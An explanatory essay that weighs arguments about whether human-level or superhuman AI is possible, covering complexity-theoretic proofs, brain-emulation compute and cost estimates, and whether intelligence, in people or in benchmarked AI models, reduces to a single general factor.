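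Van Rooij and colleagues make this as easy for her as they can. The samples contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program definitely exists. The program doesn't even have to be good. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those a human might show in situation s. A random choice is human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program A only has to satisfy

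Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where the margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose that one behaviour in four is human-like and the margin is 1/n². If n is 100, the program has to be right 25.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia's method can also fail on most attempts, provided that its chance of success does not shrink too quickly either.

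The theorem is that this problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is intractable. A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n. When n is 100, a computer running a billion steps a second finishes a method that takes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but needs about 40 trillion years for one that takes 2^n steps.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as anything in that class, because a tractable method for solving it would give us tractable methods for all the others. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and the theorem depends on a similar unproved assumption.

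The proof works by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve one problem could use the solution to solve another. The other problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It starts with a source of samples, each pairing a string of bits with a single bit. Either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which of these two cases holds. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

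Now suppose that Ingenia had a tractable learning method. You could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Give her method the samples, and treat each string as a "situation" and each single bit as a "behaviour".
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this a number of times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, answer that a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

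Her method must soon find a program that beats chance if a perfect predictor exists, and it can't find one if no short program beats chance. The procedure would therefore almost always give the right answer quickly. Hirahara's result rules out such a procedure, so her method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI made in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it, such as language or reasoning. They call present systems "decoys", which seem human-like only because the tests are not rigorous enough. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece, because tractable methods for making and combining the pieces would together be a tractable method for making the whole, which they argue cannot exist.

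### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) accepts Hirahara's result but rejects the way the proof uses it. Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from almost any source. A method could be excellent at learning what people do and still be useless on those samples, so the proof doesn't rule out such a method.

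The proof does work if Ingenia's method has to succeed on any source of samples. But it then shows that no tractable method can learn every pattern a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour is a particular kind of source. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. Nobody has shown that the patterns in human behaviour are among the unlearnable ones.

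Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. If we replace human behaviour with ImageNet photographs and their labels, every step of the proof works as it did before, and we would conclude that no tractable method can learn to classify the photographs. But neural networks learned to do so in 2012. In case ImageNet seems like a fluke, he adds that the same proof would rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is certainly easy.

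NP-hardness is a claim about the worst cases, so it doesn't establish how hard a particular case is. Guerzhoy compares the theorem to a claim about satisfiability problems, which involve deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions. These problems are NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve them quickly if each condition depends on at most two values. To show that a particular problem is hard, one has to look at its structure, which van Rooij and colleagues did not do for human behaviour.

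Language models clearly do better than chance at written conversation, since their replies are usually things a person might have written, while almost every random string of letters is gibberish. This contradicts the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard of doing slightly better than chance. They could answer that conversation is only a small part of human behaviour and that machines may do far worse on the rest. They may be right, but we would have to test the machines to find out.

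The proof's only restriction on the source of samples is that a fast program must be able to generate them. Guerzhoy replies that this is far too weak, because it allows sources that no human resembles. One example is a source whose "behaviours" come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output.

A defender might say that people can carry out such procedures too, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy finds it hard to build a proof on this. If the data include the person's written steps, the pattern may be easy to learn. If the data leave them out, the task may become unreasonable. For example, nobody can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but we don't conclude from this that people lack intelligence.

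A repaired proof would also have to allow for inductive bias, the tendency of each learning method to favour some patterns over others. For instance, the networks that learned ImageNet had a design that suits photographs. Some design may suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy is right that van Rooij and colleagues have not disproved this, though he doesn't claim that such a design exists or that human behaviour is learnable.

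He has since published his reply in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that carried the theorem, and added an argument from evolution. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, he argues, then either most computer scientists are wrong about NP-hard problems, or we exist by an exponentially unlikely accident.

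This is a problem for anyone who claims that *creating* human-level cognition is intractable, as van Rooij and colleagues do in their abstract. It doesn't affect their narrower claim about learning from samples of behaviour, since evolution had no such samples to learn from. The dilemma is also less strict than Guerzhoy suggests. Intractability describes how quickly the computation required grows as problems get bigger, and evolution solved one problem of one size, with a whole planet and billions of years available. But the same point weakens the theorem. It doesn't specify how complex situations must be before learning becomes infeasible, so even a flawless proof would not show whether human life is past that point.

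### Complex systems and exact models

Landgrebe and Smith draw a stronger conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible whatever method engineers use, because nobody can build a model of a complex system like the brain that would run on a computer.

A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, has several features that the usual methods of physics cannot handle. Simon (2023) lists seven in a review of their book, including the following three. A complex system is driven: a steady supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium. It depends on context, so that even the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can become a huge difference later. An equation fitted to yesterday's behaviour may therefore be wrong today. In a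 later essay, *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith put the climate in the same class as the brain and say that models will never fully capture either.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will write down exact equations for a brain and solve them. But as Simon points out, that is normal. Physicists usually can't solve the equations exactly even for three bodies attracting one another by gravity, so they approximate. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to show that no workable approximation will ever be good enough for general intelligence, and the failure of exact models doesn't show that. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, likewise objects that they prove at most that it is impossible in practice with current mathematics.

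The atmosphere shows why approximation may be enough. It is chaotic, so a simulation drifts away from the real weather within a few weeks and can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next spring. The simulation still produces realistic weather, with storms and dry spells that could have happened. A simulated brain would presumably drift away from the original too. It might stop predicting what that person will say on a given day but still say the sort of thing a person would. The emulation argument requires no more than this, since Chalmers asked only for approximate patterns of behaviour.

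The bigger problem is the premise that a generally intelligent machine must contain a model of a brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* puts this premise first in its short summary of the book's argument, saying that to build general intelligence, engineers must emulate the kind of system that produces it in humans. But a machine can match an ability without copying the system that has it. An agency replacing a sick translator needs someone who can translate, whether or not that person's brain works the same way. Current language models translate well, though they were not designed to model the brain's dynamics.

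Landgrebe and Smith's second defence is that the world is complex too. According to Simon, they think a general intelligence would need an adequate overall model either of the brain or of its environment, and that both are out of reach. But people don't have such a model of their environment. A nurse deals with patients, relatives and broken equipment without equations for any of them. If she can manage with rough and partial knowledge, we need a further reason to think a machine could not.

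In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith accepts that machine learning can beat humans in confined settings where rules determine everything, but he denies that it can discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment, as he says the human brain does every day. Unlike a claim about equations, this claim about what machines can learn is one we can test. Conversation is an open-ended activity that no rule book covers, and within months of his remark, chatbots were holding conversations on almost any subject. This counts against Smith's claim but doesn't refute it, because text is a much narrower environment than a hospital ward.

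Landgrebe and Smith, in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, are unimpressed by language models, which they say merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols given the huge bodies of text used in training. This fairly describes a model trained only to predict text. It fits less well once developers have trained the model further by rewarding correct solutions, because the most likely answer in the original text may be wrong. In any case, we can't tell how good a machine's answers can get from a description of how it produces them.

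### What a proof can settle

Mathematicians can prove that a machine will never do a task, provided they define both exactly. Guerzhoy gives the example of an n-gram model, a simple ancestor of the language model. It chooses each word by looking only at a fixed number of words before it. Such a model can't add every pair of whole numbers, because some numbers are too long to fit in the text it looks at, and no amount of training data will change that.

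General intelligence is different because nobody has exactly defined what humans can do. Guerzhoy sorts the arguments against language models by the kind of limit proposed. Some critics argue that no computer could produce human-level language at all, some that doing so would take too long, and some that the models cannot represent what is needed. Others argue that language is not a computational process. Guerzhoy was surprised to find that many of the arguments amount to a more modest claim, that a model could do the job in principle but cannot learn to do it from a feasible amount of data. How much data a model needs depends on the patterns in human language and on the model's design, and researchers have to discover both by measurement.

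The emulation argument isn't a proof either. It assumes that a computer can simulate physics, or at least that engineers can exploit it, and that nothing outside physics affects the brain. The evidence for both assumptions is good, but an experiment could in principle overturn either one. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, it will probably happen before anyone formally proves that such a system is possible.

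## What it would cost to imitate a brain in silicon

Even if a computer could imitate a brain in principle, it might be hopelessly slow or expensive in practice. Kelly argued in 2017 that two very different machines with limited time and memory won't run the same process at the same speed. He concluded that equivalent thinking requires an equivalent substrate, the physical material that does the computing. Human-like thought would therefore need human-like tissue, and he thought it would be cheaper to have a baby.

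The premise is true, but the conclusion about tissue doesn't follow from it. A machine that has to keep up with a brain in real time needs speed, and many materials might be fast enough.

When one machine imitates another, it usually performs several of its own operations for each operation of the original. Programmers call the extra work overhead. Suppose a laptop imitates an old games console and is 1,000 times faster than it. If the laptop needs 100 operations for each one of the console's, the game runs ten times too fast. If it needs 10,000, the game runs ten times too slowly. Kelly's argument works only if the overhead of imitating a brain is greater than silicon's speed advantage, and he gave no figures for either.

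The overhead depends mostly on how much detail the imitation includes. Kelly is surely right that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10^15 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second for a simple network model to 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. Nobody will ever build a computer that can do the molecular simulation. But an imitation may not need that much detail, just as the laptop can run the console's game without simulating the console's atoms.

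### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts about how much detail matters. His main method is to count signals. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical spike to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. At each synapse the spike nudges the next neuron's voltage up or down by some amount, called the weight. The computing needed is therefore roughly

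synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike a second on average. At the low end he allows one FLOP per spike, because adding a weight to a voltage is a single addition. At the high end he allows 100, in case the timing and chemistry of the synapse matter too. This gives

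- low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP per second
- high: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP per second

Two of the four orders of magnitude between these figures come from uncertainty about what a synapse computes. The other two come from the difficulty of counting synapses and measuring how often neurons fire. Synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death, and electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, but Carlsmith relies on a calculation that even 1.8 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

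A simulation must also compute when each neuron fires. A simple model of firing takes roughly 10,000 FLOP per second per neuron, and a classic detailed one takes about a million. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP per second, so the total stays near Carlsmith's range. But some recent neural-network models of single neurons need up to 10^10 FLOP per second each. If every neuron needed such a model, the total would be 10^21.

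Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent, and says neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

### The bill in chips

In 2020, a graphics chip that did about 10^14 FLOP per second cost roughly $10,000, so reaching Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 would have taken ten chips, or $100,000. Nvidia's more recent Blackwell Ultra does about 5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, which Carlsmith guesses is precise enough, so one chip would provide about five times his best guess.

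Accounting for memory greatly changes the estimate. A Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so at one byte per synapse, the weights alone would fill hundreds of chips. The table uses a power draw of 1,400 watts per chip and a price of $40,000, a round figure because Nvidia publishes no list price.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per second | 10^13 | 10^17 |
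| Chips needed for the arithmetic | 1 | 20 |
| Memory needed | 100 terabytes | 1,000 terabytes |
| Chips needed for the memory | about 350 | about 3,500 |
| Price of the chips | $14 million | $140 million |
| Power draw | 0.5 megawatts | 4.9 megawatts |

A brain runs on about 20 watts. On these figures, Kelly is right that a person is a much cheaper way to get human thought than a machine, and he was right to mention memory as well as time. The table understates the machine's requirements, because it leaves out cooling and networking and assumes that every chip works at full speed.

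Actual simulations have been much less efficient. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. It ran on a supercomputer capable of 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP per second, well above Carlsmith's best guess for a whole brain, but was still 578 times slower than real time. At that efficiency, running it in real time would take about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, some 65 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Zanichelli and colleagues say the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the links between processors, not arithmetic.

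A factor of 578 is a serious obstacle, but engineers can reduce it with faster links, more memory or a simpler model of the neuron. It is no reason to think that only tissue can do what a brain does.

### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the report, identifies a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware, as the field's main barrier. To emulate a particular brain, researchers need its connectome, a map of all its neurons and the synapses between them. They also need to know how those neurons behave.

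Researchers have completed connectomes, or maps of the connections between neurons, only for small animals. They have about ten for the worm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and several for the fruit fly, including whole brains of up to 140,000 neurons. They have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish but are still correcting the maps. The largest mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, of which researchers have fully checked only about 2 per cent. The largest human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and its first release contained 104 fully checked cells out of about 16,000.

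Most of the money goes to checking. Software traces each neuron through thousands of microscope images, and people then correct its mistakes. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and a further $7–21 billion to check, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a preprint claiming that a software system called PATHFINDER makes checking 84 times faster on high-quality images. If that speedup held for the whole mouse brain, checking would cost about $80–250 million.

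The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human brain with 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The companion sheet projects about $1 a neuron by 2030, which would bring the human brain down to $86 billion. It uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human as thresholds. The projection is optimistic for people, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. Images of one human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would also fill at least 2 zettabytes, about an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, although compression might reduce that a hundredfold.

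Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring would not be enough to simulate it. The worm's wiring has been available since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models now reproduce specific behaviours of the worm and some circuits of the fly. A wiring map shows which neurons connect but reveals little about how strongly they affect one another, or about the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Researchers could learn some of this by recording the activity of every neuron, but they have not recorded even 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Mouse brain tissue scatters light too much for microscopes to see individual cells deep inside it.

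Researchers who build large simulations fill in the missing data by guessing. One model in the report has 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, but its designers inferred the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show a synapse. In November 2025 the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) announced a supercomputer simulation of the mouse cortex for "virtual experiments". Such models may be very useful to neuroscientists, but a faithful copy of a human brain looks a long way off. Kelly's scepticism about copying brains is reasonable, though the missing data are a better argument for it than the material brains are made of.

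### Aeroplanes and babies

The case for strong AI doesn't depend on copying a brain, and Kelly gives the reason in his own essay. People invented "artificial flying" after watching birds flap their wings, but they built a fixed wing with propellers, which exists nowhere in biology. He expected engineers to invent new kinds of thinking in the same way. If so, we can't learn much about the cost of a machine that can do a person's job from the cost of imitating a brain neuron by neuron.

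The comparison also gives Kelly some support. An aeroplane can carry passengers across an ocean, which no bird can do, but it can't land on a twig or feed itself. Engineers reproduced only the part of flying they wanted. Strong AI has to match the full range of human cognitive work, and the success of aeroplanes doesn't show that a design unlike the brain's can do that.

Carlsmith's figures are only a loose guide to the computation needed to match the brain's abilities. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying an old steel one. A sound estimate gives a number of bricks that would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Computing power is also not enough without the right software, just as bricks alone don't make a bridge. Developers get the software by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. One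 image classifier Carlsmith mentions used about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

Training a model looks extremely expensive next to Kelly's nine months because nine months produces only a newborn. Making an engineer takes another twenty years or so, and the next one takes just as long because nobody can copy what the first one learned. Developers can train a model once and then copy it as a file. If training costs T and they run N copies, each copy's share is T/N. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training costs $10 billion and that raising and educating a person costs $500,000. Each copy's share equals the cost of one person at 20,000 copies and falls to $10,000 at a million.

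Each copy still needs chips and electricity, so a model that is expensive to run may never compete with a person on price. The copies will also share blind spots, which a million people would not. And the calculation assumes that somebody has trained a model able to do the work. But Kelly's remark about babies is a fair objection only to growing brains from tissue, because each one would have to be grown and taught separately, while a trained model can be copied.

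### Is the ceiling just above our heads?

Kelly also suspected that intelligence has limits, and that they may be close to the human level. He is right that limits exist, because any machine has finite matter and energy. But we can't infer from this where the limits are. Nothing travels faster than light, for instance, yet light is about 25 million times faster than the fastest sprinter.

Some limits on human brains come from animal biology rather than from the nature of thinking. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal takes over a millisecond to travel the length of the brain. Light in a glass fibre crosses a 100-metre hall in half a microsecond. A human brain also has to fit inside a skull that can pass through the birth canal, whereas a data centre can fill a hall that size.

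A human brain has to run on the energy its owner gets from food, which is why its neurons fire so rarely. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) explains Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A 20-watt brain could therefore erase at most about 10^22 bits a second. Carlsmith cites an estimate that synapses and cells use between 100,000 and 100 million times the minimum energy. So brains are far from the physical limit on computation, and a machine can also use megawatts of power.

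A bigger or faster machine would not necessarily be more intelligent. Elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as we do, yet they are not more intelligent than we are. A human-scale network with the wrong wiring would presumably still produce wrong answers, however fast it ran.

The best evidence that abilities can exceed the human level comes from tasks at which machines already outperform us. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing about 5 million games against itself and became far stronger than any human player. If the best human players had been close to the limit of what is possible in Go, AlphaGo Zero could not have surpassed them by so much. The same is true of chess. But these are narrow games with exact rules, so they don't show that equally large improvements on human performance are possible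 in running a company or raising a child.

In some tasks, people already perform at or near the best possible level. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no intelligence can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time. A doctor with only a few lines of a patient's history may already infer nearly everything that anyone could from them, so a more intelligent machine would have to order another test to do much better.

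## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Kelly's first objection to superhuman AI was that intelligence has many dimensions. In his 2017 essay, which also appears on The Technium, he attributes the belief that it has only one to how people picture it. They draw a line, like a scale of loudness, with a small animal near the bottom and a genius near the top, and then extend it upwards. Kelly prefers to compare a mind to a symphony, whose instruments differ in pitch and tempo as well as volume.

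### Ranking minds without a scale

The table gives invented scores out of 100 for a person and two machines.

| | Translation | Diagnosis | Planning | Average | Average with translation counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 70 | 86 | 72 | 69 |
| Machine A | 90 | 76 | 32 | 66 | 72 |
| Machine B | 94 | 82 | 94 | 90 | 91 |

Kelly is right about pairs like Machine A and the person. Machine A translates and diagnoses better but plans much worse, so neither is smarter overall. Averaging their scores ranks them, but the ranking depends on the weights. The person ranks higher if all three tasks count equally, and Machine A ranks higher if translation counts twice.

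Machine B, though, beats the person at every task, so it comes out ahead whatever weights we choose. The computer scientist Edward Felten made this point against Kelly in 2017, in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. His example was playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches and several kinds of hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than Felten, because they beat him at each skill. He thought it was an open question whether machine intelligence has many dimensions. If it does, he expected machines to overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another.

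A reader objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. That is true, so nobody could ever certify that a machine beats us at everything. But we can still compare a machine with people at translation, diagnosis and any other work we care about.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell makes much the same reply as Felten. Even if intelligence has many dimensions, a machine could exceed us on all the ones that matter. A squirrel may remember more acorns than any forester, but that doesn't give it control over whether the forester cuts down the trees.

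None of this makes a Machine B likely. If a machine had an even chance of beating people at each of 20 unrelated tasks, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of beating them at all 20. That chance is much higher if a machine that is good at one task is usually good at the others. Kelly's prediction that no such machine will appear therefore depends partly on how strongly different abilities are correlated, which researchers can measure.

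### The general factor in people and animals

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single score for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the differences in everyone's results. If K tests all correlate with one another to the same degree, r, the general factor accounts for

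(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variance, which is a measure of how much the scores differ. For ten unrelated tests, r is 0 and the share is 10 per cent. If r is 0.4, the share is 46 per cent.

In people, a single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores, according to Krakauer's (2026) review of the evidence in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Psychologists who build different sets of tests get general factors that correlate with one another at more than 0.95. The factor also predicts how well people do at school and at work. "Smarter" therefore means something when we compare two people, though a single number leaves out about half of the differences between them.

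The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can arise without a general ability. Suppose each person has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test uses 50 of them picked at random. Any two tests then share about 25 skills, half of what each one needs, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the general factor accounts for 55 per cent of the variance, well within the range found in human test scores, even though nobody in this example has general intelligence. Krakauer mentions another possibility, that skills help one another develop.

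Kelly could accept all of this, since Thomson's picture of the mind is close to his own. But he can't conclude that a single score is uninformative just because the mind has many skills.

The evidence on animals is thinner. Krakauer cites a study that found a general factor in mice, and Dolan (2024) reports in *Canine intelligence* that researchers at Eötvös Loránd University found one in dogs. But the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intellectual skills correlate poorly between species, and to some extent within them.

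Even a strong factor in dogs would only help us compare one dog with another. The New Atlantis, in a post supporting Kelly, notes that dogs read human tone and gesture in ways chimpanzees can't, while crows use tools in ways dogs can't, and concludes that it isn't really meaningful to ask which is the most intelligent. The post concedes that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others, but denies that this undermines the argument. That seems right for comparisons between species. Comparing people with machines raises the same problem, because they are at least as different as dogs and crows.

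### General factors in machines

Researchers can run the same calculation on AI, using models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests, but their results disagree. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found only one. According to Krakauer, they used 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and their factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled stored knowledge and they saw little sign that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

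Krakauer's own figure is higher still, with one factor accounting for 90 per cent of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. By the formula above, this implies an average correlation of nearly 0.9. But five benchmarks are very few, and a single factor would account for 20 per cent of the variance even if they were unrelated.

He also argues that the factor is breaking up. On a set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when developers had begun training models to reason at length. This would fit Kelly's expectation that AI will split into many specialised minds. But the later group contains only four models, and random scores for so few could easily produce a figure of 64 per cent. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to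 confirm the change.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a weaker general factor in a broader set of tests. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, he reports that one component captured about half the variance and a much smaller one was of borderline significance. Models that scored high on the smaller component were good at operating software but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who glanced at this pattern recognised it as that of Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

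These figures are hard to compare because each depends on which models and tests the researchers chose. A factor analysis can find only the dimensions that its tests cover, and the *ADELE technical blog* illustrates this with the conflict between Burnell's three factors and Ilić's one. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), who analyse more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography*, also warn that leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise. Noise that affects each test separately lowers the correlations between tests, so it would hide a general factor rather than create one.

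### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Epoch AI condenses each model's benchmark scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is difficult because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Old models would score zero on the newest ones, and new models get nearly everything right on the oldest. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain how to link the benchmarks. They had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

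They give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If its capability is one unit higher, it should score 73 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 95 per cent on one with a slope of 3.

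Software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It can then compare two models that have no test in common, if other models connect them. For example, if a 2023 model took only old tests and a 2025 model took only new ones, the software can estimate how much harder the new tests are from the scores of models that took some of both.

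The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would change none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published index instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is 15 per cent higher, but that does not make it 15 per cent smarter, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

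In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto made an earlier attempt at a combined measure, which related performance to the computation used in training. Ho and colleagues do not assume this relationship, but they do assume that a single number can describe a model's capabilities. They write that this is "of course not the case" and that they assumed it for simplicity. Their index is therefore not evidence that intelligence has one dimension.

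How well the index predicts scores is better evidence. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for 81 per cent of the variance on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several Claude models do worse than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better on it than predicted.

The index has the same weakness as any average. If somebody split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count roughly twice, and double-counting was enough to reverse a ranking in the table of invented scores. Ho and colleagues also think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Their data include no human scores, so the index ranks models only against each other and can't show whether any of them is smarter than we are.

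### Why machine scores rise together

The general factor in AI scores may have little to do with the nature of intelligence. Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers enough years. Height and vocabulary also correlate among children aged five to fifteen, because older children are taller and know more words. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models was 0.73, and cautioned that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

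Developers also train models on overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer points out, and a model that has absorbed more of that text may do better on history, law and chemistry at once. If they had trained one model only on chemistry and another only on law, the correlation might vanish.

Commercial pressure could have the same effect. Burnham contrasts a "deep" explanation with a "contingent" one. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one separately. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both cases.

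The difference matters for forecasting. If the deep explanation is right, models should also improve at skills nobody trained them for. If the contingent one is right, every gain costs money, and progress will be broad only while the investment continues. Burnham takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic worked hard on programming without getting exceptional results in advanced mathematics. He suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual.

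The choice of tests can also hide what models can't do. A general factor describes differences between models, so tasks on which every model scores zero have no effect on it, and neither do tasks that every model gets right.

This helps to explain how a strong general factor can coexist with the uneven abilities that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. She argues that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, while AI systems excel at some problems and fail at others that look similar to us. Suppose three models score 90, 92 and 95 on hard mathematics and 10, 12 and 15, respectively, on reading clocks. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet each model is much better at mathematics than at reading clocks.

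### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this jaggedness to make a general case against ranking minds. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goal in more kinds of environment, but no finite mind can achieve every goal in every environment. Humans, for example, do badly in the deep sea and can't detect electric fields in water.

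To measure intelligence with a single score, someone would have to sort all possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any way of doing this is arbitrary. One reasonable model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, and another equally reasonable one would give a very different answer. For example, finding objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated visual processing, but it is not clear that this belongs in the same score as verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what most people's minds do.

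Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI mixes superhuman abilities with failures that few people would share. An image classifier may identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after a change to the picture that no person would notice. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers that made such mistakes were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics often treat these mistakes as proof that the system understands nothing, but humans have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from optical illusions that humans lack general intelligence.

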